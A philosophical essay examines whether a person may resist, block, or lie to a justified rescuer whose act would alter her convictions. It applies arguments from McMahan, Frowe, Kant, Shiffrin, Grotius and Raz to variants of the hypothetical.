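The bombers' profession might strengthen the villagers' case. Soldiers have a special duty to accept some danger to spare civilians, and the villagers might only be enforcing it. McMahan doubts that this duty requires soldiers to give up their lives, and according to a US Army and Marine Corps manual that recognises the duty, it does not. Also, not every duty is enforceable. If you owe a charity a large donation and are away climbing a mountain, the charity may not take the money from your bank account. Even if the bombers had an enforceable duty to bear the harm, McMahan would be confident only that the villagers may turn the debris aside.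 He would be less sure about the explosion, and he doubts that the duty would permit them to use the plane as a shield.

These distinctions apply by analogy to the aerosol. Suppose the patients have recovered but some of the aerosol is still drifting towards Ines's flat. Switching on the fan that blows it back into the doctor's office would be like turning the debris aside, so McMahan's reasoning gives it some support. Dragging the doctor in front of her vent to block it would use him as a shield, which even Quong's permission would not cover.

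### Is the permission stronger when values are at stake?

None of these arguments concerns a change of values, so applying them to Ines requires an inference. In the interview, Quong describes the permission as covering serious harm as well as death, which could include the loss of one's convictions. To test whether it does, imagine that Ines could save a stranger's life by taking a pill that would permanently remove her faith. Most people would probably say that she may refuse, just as she may refuse to give up her legs. They would be much less willing to accept her refusal if the pill only made her support a different football team. So it seems permissible for people to give their central convictions extra weight when deciding whether to help. If Kagan is right that this weight can't be limited to decisions about helping, it should also count for something when Ines decides whether to harm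 the doctor.

One might even argue that the permission is stronger for convictions than for life. McMahan traces a person's permission to defend herself to her relation to herself, and the aerosol seems to affect that relation more directly than a bodily injury would. A man who loses a leg still has the concerns that made him want to keep it, whereas Ines would lose the concerns themselves. If the permission exists to let people live by what they care about rather than always serve the impartial good, it would be strange for it to protect her leg but not what she cares about.

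However, the relation McMahan has in mind is *self-identity*, which means simply being the same person. On most views Ines will still be Ines after the release, with her own interests and new convictions that she will regard as hers. If she died, nobody would stand in that relation to her. A dying person therefore loses something that Ines keeps, which suggests that the permission is weaker in Ines's case than it would be if her life were at stake.

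The comparison with death depends on both how much extra weight she may give a loss and how bad the loss is. She might be entitled to give her convictions as much extra weight as her life, but losing them would still count for less if it is less bad than dying. If losing them is about as serious as losing her eyes or legs, the permission should allow her to do roughly what she could do to save those. Her values are close to who she is, which is a reason to include them in the permission, but this doesn't show that they count for more than a life.

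### Injuring the doctor

Killing the doctor would be very hard to justify in this way, even if the patients were already safe. Ines would be killing a person who has a right to live in order to avoid a loss that is probably less bad than death. If she were permitted to do that, then on McMahan's reasoning she would also be permitted to shake the woman off the bridge to save her faith.

Now suppose the bridge is low, so that if you run across it to escape the killer, the woman will fall into shallow water and only break her arm. Many people would think that you may run, but that you must try to make it up to her afterwards. Your death would be so much worse than her injury that you could justify running as the lesser evil, without any special permission to favour yourself, and a stranger could even push her aside for you.

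The same reasoning could help Ines once the patients have recovered. Suppose the doctor is standing in front of the fan switch, unaware that some of the aerosol is still drifting, and she can reach the switch in time only by shoving him hard enough to break his arm. If losing her convictions is about as bad as losing her sight, the injury she prevents is much greater than the one she causes. She may shove him, though he has kept his right and she will owe him something for it. A passing stranger may shove him too.

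Before the release, the 100 patients rule out this justification, and Ines has to rely on an agent-relative permission. McMahan's view of the insulin case is the closest guide. He holds that an insulin owner with no duty to give up his supply may thwart the passer-by, but not by seriously harming her. By that standard, Ines could perhaps hold the doctor's wrist or push him away from the valve, but breaking his arm would probably be too much. Quong's qualification about the five people on the track leaves open whether he would allow more.

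McMahan doesn't say how great the owner's loss would be, though, and a threat to someone's conscience might justify more force than a threat to a supply of medicine. Whether Ines may break the doctor's arm therefore depends heavily on whether she may stop the rescue at all. If she may not shut the vent, she certainly may not break his arm to stop the rescue. If she may shut it even though 100 people will die, her convictions must matter a great deal, and the added harm of one broken arm would make stopping the rescue wrong only if the case were already close.

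## May the target block the interference if this leaves others unsaved?

Suppose Ines shuts the vent, so that the rescue fails without her touching anyone. McMahan thinks we should ask whether blocking a rescue in this way is permissible before asking whether justified threateners are liable. If it is wrong for the target to stop the rescue at all, it is wrong however gently she does it and whether or not the doctor is liable.

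### Jamming the bomb doors

McMahan imagines that instead of shooting the plane down, the five villagers can use a remote control to jam its bomb doors without harming the bombers. If they do, the plane flies home and the villagers live, but enemy soldiers kill the 100 civilians.

He assumes, as part of the case, that the villagers have no duty to save the civilians themselves if they would die doing so. If they could destroy the military target by hand but would die under the debris, they may stay at home. It then seems easy to conclude that they needn't let someone else kill them in rescuing the civilians either, provided they can stop the rescue without doing any further harm.

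A trolley case supports this step. The trolley is heading for five people, and a man is trapped on the side track. A bystander has a switch that would send the trolley towards the man. The man has two switches, one that would turn the trolley onto himself and one that would disable the bystander's switch. Nearly everyone agrees that he may decline to turn the trolley onto himself, although five people will die. McMahan concludes that he may also disable the bystander's switch.

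One could object that the man merely fails to help if he leaves the first switch alone, but stops somebody else from helping if he uses the second. That difference often matters. You need not give a freezing stranger your only coat, but you may not snatch away one that a neighbour is handing him. You would lose nothing, however, by letting the neighbour go ahead, whereas the trapped man would lose his life whether he turned the trolley himself or let the bystander turn it. The size of that loss is why he may leave the first switch alone. McMahan's step is therefore reasonable, unless stopping a rescue is morally much like killing the people it would have saved.

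### Killing people and preventing their rescue

The numbers seem to count against the villagers. The trapped man lets five people die to save one, but the villagers would let 100 die to save five. If the bombers act proportionately in killing five people to save 100, it may look obviously disproportionate for the villagers to save the same five by letting the 100 die.

McMahan answers that proportionality depends on how people come to die as well as on how many do. He compares two cases of self-defense against a murderer. In the first, your only weapon is a grenade that will also kill two bystanders, and you may not use it. In the second, you can kill the murderer without hurting anyone else, but you know he is a surgeon due to perform two life-saving operations tomorrow that nobody else can perform. Two innocent people will die if you defend yourself in either case, yet doing so seems permissible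 in the second.

His explanation is that deaths you cause by preventing a rescue weigh less than deaths you cause by killing. He cites the philosopher Matthew Hanser, who argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is a separate category, morally closer to letting them die than to killing them. If that is right, the raid and jamming the doors could both be proportionate, even though the raid saves many lives on balance and jamming the doors loses just as many.

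The surgeon, however, is trying to murder you, while the bombers are acting permissibly. Perhaps we accept the two patients' deaths so readily because stopping a murder is especially important. To test this, suppose the threat is instead an avalanche, which you can escape only by driving into a narrow tunnel, where your car will delay an ambulance long enough for its two patients to die. Most people would probably say that you may drive in. Since nobody is attacking you, an attacker's guilt can't explain why the two deaths weigh less. The intuition is less secure if the vehicle behind you is a hospital train with many more patients.

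The distinction is also hard to draw in some cases. If Ines shuts the vent before the release, she prevents a rescue. If the patients have been breathing the aerosol for an hour and need another hour of it, shutting the vent is more like taking away medicine they already have. McMahan's reasoning therefore supports her better if she acts early.

He accepts that if enough civilians were at stake, the villagers would have to leave the bomb doors alone and die. The number could even be so large that they would have to actively give up their lives, and he leaves open whether this second threshold is higher than the first. His conclusion about 100 civilians is provisional, because he simply assumes that 100 is below the threshold.

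The argument applies only to people who still have a right against the harm. McMahan thinks that someone who is liable to a harm usually may not prevent it, even by harmless means. If the neighbour had infected the patients out of hatred and had become liable to lose that hatred, he would probably have to leave the vent open. McMahan makes an exception for a liable person who can distribute the harm more justly than anyone else could. The neighbour might qualify if he could divert the aerosol to a guiltier accomplice.

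### Frowe's case against harmless thwarting

Helen Frowe thinks that the workman on the side track may not stop the engineer, even if he can do so without hurting her. *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (Frowe 2018) treats the engineer's choice as a case of rescue. Ordinarily we have a duty to rescue people unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from us or violate someone's rights. Frowe argues that when neither exception applies, we must carry out the rescue even if it harms innocent people.

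Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, restate her argument for the engineer's duty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what she infers about the workman. Put together, the reasoning goes like this:

1. You must minimise harm to others when you can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
2. By turning the trolley, the engineer would minimise harm without violating anyone's rights. (She would infringe the workman's right, but permissibly.)
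3. Turning the trolley would not cost her an unreasonable amount.
4. So the engineer must turn the trolley.
5. If morality requires her to turn it, morality cannot also permit the workman to prevent this.
6. So the workman may not prevent it, even by harmlessly jamming the switch.

Frowe also thinks the workman may not kill the engineer to save himself once the five are safe. The duty to save the five can't explain this, because they no longer need help. Her reason is that the engineer is not liable to be killed, and killing one person to save another is not the lesser evil. Quong would reply that the workman has an agent-relative permission, but Frowe doubts that such permissions exist.

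She gives her reasons in an interview with Daniel Rhodes, *Self-Defense, Necessary Force, and the Ethics of Modern Warfare*. She agrees with Kagan and Quong that such permissions, if they existed, would cover harming people as well as refusing to help them. But she argues that nobody has shown that they help to justify harming people, so we have good reason to doubt that they justify refusing to help.

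She still thinks that you may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, but that you can have a duty to accept a broken arm. In her view, a duty to rescue is a duty to make yourself useful to others, and because people are not mere tools, there is a limit to what they must sacrifice to be useful. *Help! The Ethics of Rescue* (Frowe 2026) develops this idea into a general theory of rescue. The theory rejects agent-relative prerogatives and closely connects your right not to save people with the wrongness of forcing you to save them. Frowe also uses it to examine the duty to act on lesser-evil justifications.

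The theory seems to give the workman no excuse for jamming the switch, though this is an inference. The five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so he can't complain that anyone is using him to save them.

Ines's case is slightly different because air reaches the wards only while her vent is open, so the patients need something of hers. If keeping the vent open counts as making herself useful, Frowe's theory might permit her to shut it, since her convictions seem to matter about as much as a leg. The theory would not permit her to jam the doctor's valve by remote control in a building where the air took another route to the wards. It would be odd if her permission to resist depended on the air's route. Frowe could reply that the patients need only the open vent, not the aerosol's effect on Ines. On that reading, Ines is in much the same position as the workman.

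### Must the doctor release the aerosol?

Philosophers have objected to all three premises of Frowe's argument that the engineer must turn the trolley. Some think turning it would violate the workman's rights, and others think having to become a killer is itself an unreasonable burden. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer agree with Frowe on both points but reject the first premise. Graham (2023) also rejects that premise in *Must we turn the trolley?* and adds Frances Kamm's independent argument that the engineer may leave the trolley alone.

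Gordon-Solmon and Pummer begin with Frowe's concession that the reasons for preventing harm and the reasons against infringing a right are sometimes exactly equal, and that the agent may then do either. Such cases would be very rare, because a small addition to one side would break the tie. If saving five lives exactly balanced killing the workman, the engineer would have a duty to turn the trolley if she could also save a sixth person's leg.

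They reply that the reasons might be only roughly balanced. Someone choosing between two otherwise identical law firms has more reason to pick the one that pays slightly better. But someone torn between a career in law and one in philosophy can remain torn after the law firm raises its offer a little, because the careers are good in such different ways. Saving lives and respecting a person's right may be similarly hard to compare, so saving one more life need not settle what the engineer must do.

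So there is a range of cases in which the engineer may choose whether to turn the trolley. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer illustrate this by suggesting that saving one person would not justify turning it, saving between three and 18 would make turning it optional, and saving 100 would make it a duty. The range widens as the right becomes more stringent. If the engineer had to push the workman in front of the trolley and use his body to stop it, pushing him might be permitted only if it saved at least 100 people, and a duty only if it saved more than 500.

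This proposal is at least as plausible as Frowe's view, and it fits the common opinion that the engineer may turn the trolley but need not. But it does little to help Ines. On these figures, 100 lives would be enough to create a duty to release the aerosol even if it killed her as a side effect. Her right over her convictions is probably somewhat less stringent than her right not to be killed, so fewer lives should be enough to create the doctor's duty.

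A principle of Derek Parfit's supports the same conclusion. Roughly, it forbids treating people in ways they would lack sufficient reason to agree to. McMahan, who does not commit himself to the principle, observes that the five villagers could rationally consent to die so that 100 civilians might live, but the civilians could not rationally consent to die to save the five. On this principle, the bombers would have a duty to drop the bomb. The 100 patients could make the same argument for the release, although Ines might answer that nothing could give her sufficient reason to consent to losing her faith.

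So Frowe and her critics could agree that the doctor must act when there are 100 patients. To defend shutting the vent, Ines has to challenge the fifth step, the inference from his duty to a restriction on her.

### Does the doctor's duty restrict Ines?

It is sometimes permissible to prevent another person from doing their duty. Suppose two fathers whose children have been bitten by snakes arrive at an unattended clinic with one dose of antivenom. Each has a duty to try to get it for his own child, and each may try to reach it first, even though succeeding would prevent the other from getting it. Those duties depend on whose child each man is trying to save, whereas the engineer's duty comes from the five lives on the track, which give everyone a reason to want the trolley turned. A passer-by with nothing at stake who jammed the switch to save the workman would act wrongly, for the reason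 given in Frowe's fifth step.

But the workman has his life at stake. This can matter even under Frowe's first premise, on which people need not prevent harm when doing so would require an unreasonable sacrifice. If the engineer could save the five only by dying, she would not have to save them. It is hard to see why the loss of the workman's life should count for nothing.

Frowe could answer that the workman would be actively depriving five people of help, not merely deciding whether to help them. She denies that extra concern for oneself can justify harming others. Her disagreement with McMahan therefore seems to depend on whether preventing a rescue is more like harming people or more like not helping them. The surgeon and avalanche examples support McMahan's view, at least when few lives are at stake.

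There is another reason to doubt that the rescuer's duty is what restricts the target. Suppose the doctor will go blind if he releases the aerosol. He then has no duty to release it, but he decides to anyway. The fifth step now gives Ines no reason to leave the vent open, even though the same 100 patients will die if she shuts it and she stands to lose exactly what she did before. It would be strange if the doctor's courage made it easier for her to justify stopping him. Frowe might reply that Ines still owes it to the patients not to interfere. But she would presumably owe them this in the original case too, so the patients' need, not the doctor's duty, would be what made shutting the vent wrong.

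Rodin's "greater good obligation" fits this diagnosis better. He describes it in *The lesser evil obligation* (2017) as a complement to the familiar lesser-evil justification for acting against someone's right. The obligation falls on the person whom the right benefits. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Ethics of War*, which contains the chapter, Rodin thinks it would be wrong to kill a million culpable attackers to defend one innocent child, although every one of them is liable.

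Ines would not be killing anyone, and her patients are innocent, so Rodin's example is not a close match for her case. Under a similar obligation, she would presumably keep her right over her convictions but have to refrain from enforcing it when enough lives were at stake. The doctor could then still owe her something afterwards, including the antidote.

### Two patients, 100 or 10,000

These disagreements don't affect the mask. It leaves the patients' treatment exactly as it was, so even Frowe's argument gives no reason against it.

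An intermediate case is more difficult. Ines has no mask, but she has an air purifier that would protect her by drawing off some of the aerosol. Two of the 100 patients would then get too little and die, but the other 98 would still be saved. McMahan's reasoning probably implies that she may switch the purifier on, since two lives were not too many in the surgeon example. Frowe's probably implies that she may not, because the doctor has a duty to save all the patients he can.

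If there are only two patients in the building, the doctor may not be justified, because two lives may not outweigh one person's central convictions by enough. Ines could then resist him as she could any unjust attacker. If two lives are just enough to justify releasing the aerosol, then on McMahan's reasoning she may still shut the vent. On Frowe's she may not, because Frowe holds that a justified rescuer ordinarily has a duty to act. On Frowe's view, a slight increase in the number of patients could therefore take Ines abruptly from being free to fight the doctor off to having to leave the vent open. McMahan's view allows a range of cases in between, where the doctor may release the aerosol and Ines may harmlessly stop him.

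With 10,000 patients, Ines almost certainly has to leave the vent open. Frowe reaches this result through the doctor's duty, and McMahan through the threshold at which people must let a justified threatener infringe their rights. Anyone who thinks Ines may still shut the vent would have to value one person's convictions above saving 10,000 people.

The original case has 100 patients, and McMahan's example has 100 civilians. But his villagers would save five lives by jamming the doors, so 20 civilians would die for each villager saved, whereas Ines would let 100 people die to protect only herself. To match McMahan's ratio, her case would need 20 patients. He could reply that each villager has only one life to lose, and that none of them would have a greater duty to die if she lived there alone. Yet he treats proportionality as depending partly on how many people the defence saves, which gives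 a single villager a weaker case than five. Ines's case is weaker still if losing her convictions is less bad than dying.

### How much resistance can a threat to one's values support?

We can compare the loss of convictions with the loss of life by returning to the pill that would remove Ines's faith and save a stranger. She seemed free to refuse it. Now suppose it would save 100 strangers. If she must then swallow it, she can hardly be free to shut the vent, since she would lose no more by leaving it open. If she may still refuse the pill, McMahan's argument about the trapped man's two switches suggests that she may also shut the vent.

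Few people have firm intuitions about such a pill, but intuitions about bodily losses may be clearer. Many would think a man acted wrongly if he let 100 people die to keep his legs, but fewer would think so if he did it to stay alive. If losing one's central convictions is about as serious as losing one's legs, the threshold for Ines should be well below that for someone whose life is in danger.

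Her values might deserve more protection than this comparison suggests. Theron Pummer's *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) grounds our permissions not to help others in autonomy as well as in the sacrifice that helping would require, because without such permissions we could not pursue our own plans. A man who loses his legs has to abandon some of his plans. Ines would lose the commitments that gave her most of hers, and she would have no say in what replaced them. In terms of autonomy, her loss may therefore be worse than his. But death ends all of a person's plans, so autonomy also counts heavily in favour of saving the patients.

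Ines's reason for refusing the pill also matters. She may believe that her religion forbids her to renounce it, much as some religions forbid suicide but honour martyrs. That would be a reason not to swallow the pill, but not a reason to shut the vent, because she renounces nothing if the doctor takes her faith away against her will. Only the loss of her faith could justify blocking him. So the inference from being allowed to refuse to help to being allowed to prevent the rescue is weaker for Ines than for the trapped man, who is trying not to die in both cases.

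It also matters whether anyone could undo the change. If researchers were likely to find an antidote within a month, Ines would probably have to leave the vent open even to save far fewer than 100 patients, because no one could save them later. This is so even though she might make some decisions during that month that she could not take back.

Finally, her own convictions may require her to leave the vent open. If her religion teaches that she must give up anything to save a life, she would be letting 100 people die to keep a belief that forbids this. That weakens any defence that appeals to the importance of living by her commitments. It doesn't prove that she would wrong the 100 people, since people are sometimes permitted to fall short of their own ideals.

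These considerations suggest that Ines may shut the vent if two patients would die, and perhaps if ten would, but probably not if 100 would. If she may not shut the vent to stop the release, she also may not break the doctor's arm to stop it, whether or not he is liable to that injury.

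## May the target lie to a justified interferer?

Suppose Ines's vent has rusted open and she cannot shut it. She tells the doctor that a courier is bringing another drug, which will save the patients without affecting her. There is no courier, but the doctor believes her and calls off the release, and the patients die.

This lie has the same result for the patients as shutting the vent. If Ines may not shut the vent to stop the rescue, she may not lie to stop it either. With 100 patients, she probably may not do either. With two, perhaps she may stop the rescue, and then it matters how the lie treats the doctor and whether lying to him is easier to justify than breaking his arm. Some lies would also protect her without leaving the patients worse off.

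### Lying instead of using force

Thomson allows you to blow up the truck in the meadow only if nothing milder will stop it. If you could stop the driver by threatening to fire, Thomson thinks it would be wrong to kill him instead, even though he is a villain. Suppose he would ignore a threat but would brake if you shouted, falsely, that the ground ahead was mined. It would surely be wrong to kill him when you could stop him with a lie.

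The same reasoning applies when the other person is acting permissibly. Once the patients have recovered, Ines, who has no time to explain, is probably permitted to shove the doctor away from the fan switch to keep the last of the aerosol out of her flat, even if this breaks his arm. But if he would jump aside on hearing that there was a wasp on his collar, she should tell him that lie instead of shoving him.

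Some lies are harsher than some uses of force. If Ines could move the doctor either with a light push or by telling him that his daughter had just died, she should push him. Even if a lie is her mildest option, she may not tell it if she must not defend herself at all.

A *bluff*, a threat that one doesn't intend to carry out, is riskier than most lies because it can provoke real force. In *The Bluff*, Ferzan (2017) discusses bluffing by aggressors, not defenders. Leading theories of self-defence imply that a man who only pretends to attack keeps his rights, because he poses no threat. Ferzan argues that if he culpably makes his victim believe the attack is real, he forfeits his rights against her just as a real attacker would, but keeps them against anyone he hasn't fooled. So if Ines culpably pointed a toy gun at the doctor, he could defend himself as though it were real, but a nurse who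 recognised the toy could not. If Ines were justified in bluffing, Ferzan's argument wouldn't apply to her, though the doctor might still hit her because he believed his life was in danger.

### Does a wrongdoer have a right to the truth?

Most discussions of defensive lying start from a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. The French writer Benjamin Constant used this example in 1797 to attack the view that lying is always wrong. He argued that duties correspond to other people's rights, so we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it. He added that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

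The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had already included a similar idea in his definition of lying. According to *Catholics and Hugo Grotius’s Definition of Lying*, he held that a false statement is a lie only if it violates someone's right. One could therefore tell the murderer "Nobody is home" without lying. In the chapter *What is Lawful in War*, Grotius also allows people to deceive an enemy, but not through promises or oaths.

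Constant's principle is plausible only if it concerns truths that the hearer will use to injure someone wrongfully. A witness's true testimony injures the thief whom it helps to convict, but the court has a right to hear it. This version of the principle doesn't permit Ines's lie, because although she will suffer if the doctor learns that no courier is coming, he will act permissibly. If anything, he has an unusually strong claim to know whether another drug is coming, since 100 lives depend on it.

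Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century English writer, defended lying to the murderer differently. He thought you may lie because you have a previous obligation not to betray a man to a murderer (Timmermann 2025, introduction to *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie*). This defence relies on a duty to the victim, so the hearer's rights don't matter. But Ines is protecting herself, and if she has a relevant duty to anyone else, it is to the patients.

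### Kant's reply to Constant

Immanuel Kant answered Constant in the same year with the essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He discusses only statements that a person cannot avoid making. Timmermann (2025) explains in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* that the murderer forces the householder to say yes or no by threatening to kill him too, which is why Kant doesn't suggest keeping quiet.

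Kant objects that the phrase "a right to the truth" makes no sense, since truth isn't a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. He concedes that the householder would not wrong the murderer by lying to him, but argues that the lie would wrong humanity in general, because it would help destroy people's trust in declarations. All rights based on contracts depend on that trust.

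If Kant is right, Ines may not lie, whatever the doctor's purpose. But his argument is weak, because people go on signing contracts even though they know that almost anyone would lie to a murderer. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750.

Kant also argues that liars must answer for whatever follows from their lies. Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, not knowing that the friend has just slipped away. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant would hold the householder responsible for this death, but blameless if he had told the truth. That is too harsh on someone who had good reason to think the lie would save his friend. Ines, however, would be lying to stop the release, knowing that the patients would die, so we can hold her responsible for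 their deaths without sharing Kant's absolutism.

Kant had been more lenient earlier in his career. Public Discourse (2011) quotes his *Lectures on Ethics*, where he allows a person to give a false answer to an enemy who has seized him by the throat and wants to know where his money is, since the enemy would misuse the truth. This exception wouldn't help Ines either, because the doctor won't misuse what she tells him. By the 1790s, according to Timmermann, Kant regarded truthfulness as an absolute duty that speakers owe to themselves. Ines may agree that lying would damage her integrity and still ask whether it would wrong the doctor.

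### Shiffrin's suspended contexts

Seana Shiffrin gives another account in *Speech Matters* (2014). As Robert Mark Simpson explains in a review, she thinks lying is distinctively wrong because it undermines the reliable communication on which moral relations depend, not because it deceives people. In a *justified suspended context*, there is good reason to lift the usual presumption that people are speaking truthfully. This is why you may tell the murderer something false about where his victim is. But you may not volunteer an elaborate story, or pretend to help him while working against him.

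Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, argues that the presumption of truthfulness doesn't apply to the murderer at the door because nobody could ethically give him the information he wants. Doing so would make them complicit in his crime. She rejects the explanation that he has forfeited a right to the truth. She also rejects the view that other people's wrongdoing releases us from being truthful with them, because a wrongdoer needs relationships of trust to reform.

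Shiffrin's account doesn't rely on Constant's right to the truth, but it still depends on what the murderer intends. In a passage quoted in *Thinkers, Lies, and Freedom of Speech* (2017), another review of her book, she writes that the criminal's aim of using the information to commit a crime suspends the context. The doctor has no such aim. If Ines told him truthfully that there was no other drug, she would be helping him save 100 people. The doctor also hasn't asked about couriers, so Ines would be volunteering a fiction, which Shiffrin forbids even with a murderer.

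Simpson doubts that lies in emergencies do as much damage as Shiffrin fears. If we can rebuild moral relations with people who have used violence, he argues, we can surely rebuild them with people who have lied. He suggests that we always have a reason not to lie, but that an emergency can outweigh it. If Simpson is right, Ines can justify lying to the doctor by having a strong enough reason, even if he still has a claim to the truth.

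### Lying to someone who has done nothing wrong

It is sometimes permissible to lie to an innocent person. When you are fleeing the killer, you may not shake the woman off the bridge to her death. But suppose she would freeze in fear if you told her the truth, and would walk off at once if you told her that somebody was towing her car. Few people would object to this lie, which saves your life and only makes her take a short walk.

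You don't need an agent-relative permission to tell it, because a stranger could tell her the same thing on your behalf. Ines can justify some lies this way too. Suppose the caretaker of her building has a spare mask but lends masks only to people with asthma. If nobody else needs it, Ines may say she has asthma. She does the caretaker a small wrong to avoid a grave loss, and the patients get the aerosol as planned.

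The lie about the courier does much more harm. It doesn't injure the doctor physically, which counts in its favour on McMahan's view that someone entitled to stop a rescue may do so only if she doesn't seriously harm the rescuer. But when the doctor finds out that his patients died because he believed Ines, he may think this worse than a broken arm. The lie would also interfere with his mind, which is what Ines objects to in his treatment of her. Her interference would be far milder, though, because it wouldn't change his values and he could correct the false belief as soon as he learned the truth.

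One advantage of force over deceit is that the interferer knows he is being resisted and can respond. If Ines grabs the doctor's wrist, he can argue with her, pull free or call a colleague, but if he believes her story, he has no reason to do any of this. The lie is therefore not necessarily easier to justify than holding his wrist, though it is probably easier to justify than breaking his arm.

None of this justifies letting the patients die. For that, Ines would have to rely on an agent-relative permission to give her own loss extra weight. If such a permission covers force, it would be strange if it never covered deceit. Quong's test doesn't rule out her lie, because she isn't using the doctor: she would be just as safe if he weren't there. By contrast, she would be using a security guard if she told him the doctor was a burglar to get him to tackle the doctor. However, the permission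 gives Ines's convictions no more weight when she lies than when she shuts a vent.

She might appeal instead to the importance of her own mind. In *On the Law of War and Peace*, Grotius discusses falsehoods told to save an innocent life in a separate section from the one on enemies. The section's heading describes such falsehoods as perhaps permissible when nothing else will save that life "or something else of equal importance", and doesn't mention any wrongdoing by the hearer. In the same chapter, Grotius says I may use force against an assailant who is free from wrong, because my right to defend myself comes from nature and not from the assailant's wrongdoing.

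If Ines's convictions matter about as much as her life, these remarks seem to support her. But Grotius also warns against acts with foreseeable bad effects, unless the good we aim at is much greater. When in doubt, he says, we should favour others' interests over our own. By that standard, Ines could hardly tell the lie even if only two patients would die. McMahan's reasoning is more permissive. If she may shut the vent on two patients, she may probably lie to the doctor when the vent is stuck, and she should do so before she considers breaking his arm.

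### Silence, concealment and misleading statements

A person can keep the truth from someone without lying. Suppose the doctor needs a key to reach the ventilation shaft and asks Ines where it is, not knowing that it is in her flat. She could refuse to answer, or hide the key before he arrives and say nothing. She could tell him that the caretaker usually looks after the keys, which is true but would send him to the wrong floor. Or she could lie and say that she has never seen it.

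Refusing to answer is the easiest of these to defend. Shiffrin thinks that people need privacy and control over what they reveal, and that they don't owe others all their thoughts. Augustine, who thought every lie wrong, praises Firmus, a bishop who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers. Firmus told them that he would neither lie nor betray the man, and he did not give way even under torture. If the messengers ask whether the man is in a particular place, and silence would give him away, Augustine recommends saying that you know where he is but will never point it out.

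If Ines answers the doctor like this, he knows her position and can search her flat or break the lock. Unlike Kant's householder, she can keep quiet, because nobody is threatening to kill her unless she says yes or no. If silence would protect her just as well, she doesn't need to lie. But if the patients' need is great enough that she has to help, she must tell the doctor where the key is.

Grotius permits concealment, on the ground that nobody has to disclose everything he knows. But if Ines hides the key, she makes it harder for the doctor to find something he needs. If the patients die as a result, hiding it is closer to shutting the vent than to staying silent.

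Many people think it is better to mislead someone with a true statement than to lie. Michaelis recommended telling the murderer the truth because he would think it a lie. People can also mislead without words. Grotius describes how the Romans, besieged in the Capitol, threw loaves of bread into the enemy's camp to hide their hunger. These methods may preserve trust in what people say, which is Shiffrin's concern. But if the doctor goes to the wrong floor, it matters little to him, and not at all to the patients, whether a lie or a misleading truth sent him there. If the patients' need makes it wrong for Ines to lie to him, she may not mislead him either.

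### When the doctor relies on her word

A lie is harder to defend when the speaker has invited the hearer to depend on her. Suppose the doctor could drill another opening for the air. This would spare Ines, but it would take an hour and two patients would die. He is about to start drilling when she promises to leave her vent open, although she means to shut it. He puts the drill away, and by the time he discovers the truth it is too late to save anyone. Ines's lie has prevented a rescue that would have saved 98 patients without affecting her convictions.

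Even a wrongdoer may have some claim that people keep their promises to him. Grotius excludes promises from the deceptions he allows against enemies. Adam Smith thought a traveller should give some weight to a promise of money that a highwayman had forced out of him, unless keeping it would cost a very large sum or ruin his family. Shiffrin argues that some promises made under duress are binding, because they give the parties a way to begin settling their conflict. The doctor has forced nothing out of Ines, so his claim is stronger than the highwayman's. Smith's exceptions suggest that her potential loss still counts, but she could have avoided much of the harm by not making the promise.

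The story about the courier involves no promise, but it also exploits the doctor's trust. If another drug really were on its way, the release would be unnecessary and he would have to wait, so people in Ines's position need doctors to believe such reports. If they were free to invent them, a doctor with dying patients would have reason to ignore the next neighbour who told him about a courier, and she might lose her convictions needlessly. Shiffrin wouldn't rest her case on such predictions. But this one makes Kant's worry about trust more convincing here than it is for contracts in general, because the people who would suffer are other targets who are telling the truth.

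## Does legitimate authority remove the permission to resist?

So far the doctor has acted on his own judgement, and the case against shutting the vent has rested on how many patients would die. Now suppose an elected parliament, after open debate, has passed a law that allows a public health board, if enough lives depend on it, to order a treatment that will change a bystander's convictions. The board hears Ines's objections, then orders the doctor to release the aerosol and Ines to leave her vent open.

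With 100 patients, the orders may make little practical difference, because Ines probably had to leave the vent open anyway. But with five patients, she could perhaps have shut it before the order. If she now has to leave it open, it must be because the order gave her a duty to obey, which the doctor's lesser-evil justification did not.

### Deferring to a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known modern account of such a duty in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the *service conception* because he thought authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. According to his *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to you if you followed their directives than if you tried to follow those reasons directly. For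 instance, a man who is bad at judging when he is fit to drive does better by keeping to the legal alcohol limit.

Raz's *pre-emption thesis* says that a directive "should replace some of" your other reasons rather than be weighed alongside them (quoted in Himma, *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*). His model is an arbitrator. Going to arbitration would be pointless if the loser could reopen the dispute by weighing the original considerations again.

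Ines is probably a poor judge of how many strangers' lives outweigh her faith, since she has so much to lose. The board has heard both sides and has no stake in the result. If she would do better by following the board's decision, Raz's view implies that she must leave the vent open. She can't object that the loss would be terrible, because the board has already taken that into account.

This holds even if the board has made a mistake, since people who had to check every directive for errors would lose the benefit of having an authority. Raz leaves open whether there is an exception for *clear* mistakes, which need not be large. If only one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is obviously wrong, though perhaps by very little, while a total that is off by thousands may look normal. *Lack of Authority*, a chapter on Raz's theory, finds him reluctant to accept that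 clearly wrong directives don't bind, and concludes that his conditions for legitimacy can't rule out situations in which disobedience is warranted.

Permissions raise a difficulty when the theory is applied to Ines. If she may either shut the vent or leave it open when there are five patients, both choices comply with reason. Someone who always left it open would never go wrong, so obeying the board would seem the safer policy however little the board knew. By the same argument, a stranger could gain authority over you by ordering you to donate a kidney, since donating one is rarely wrong.

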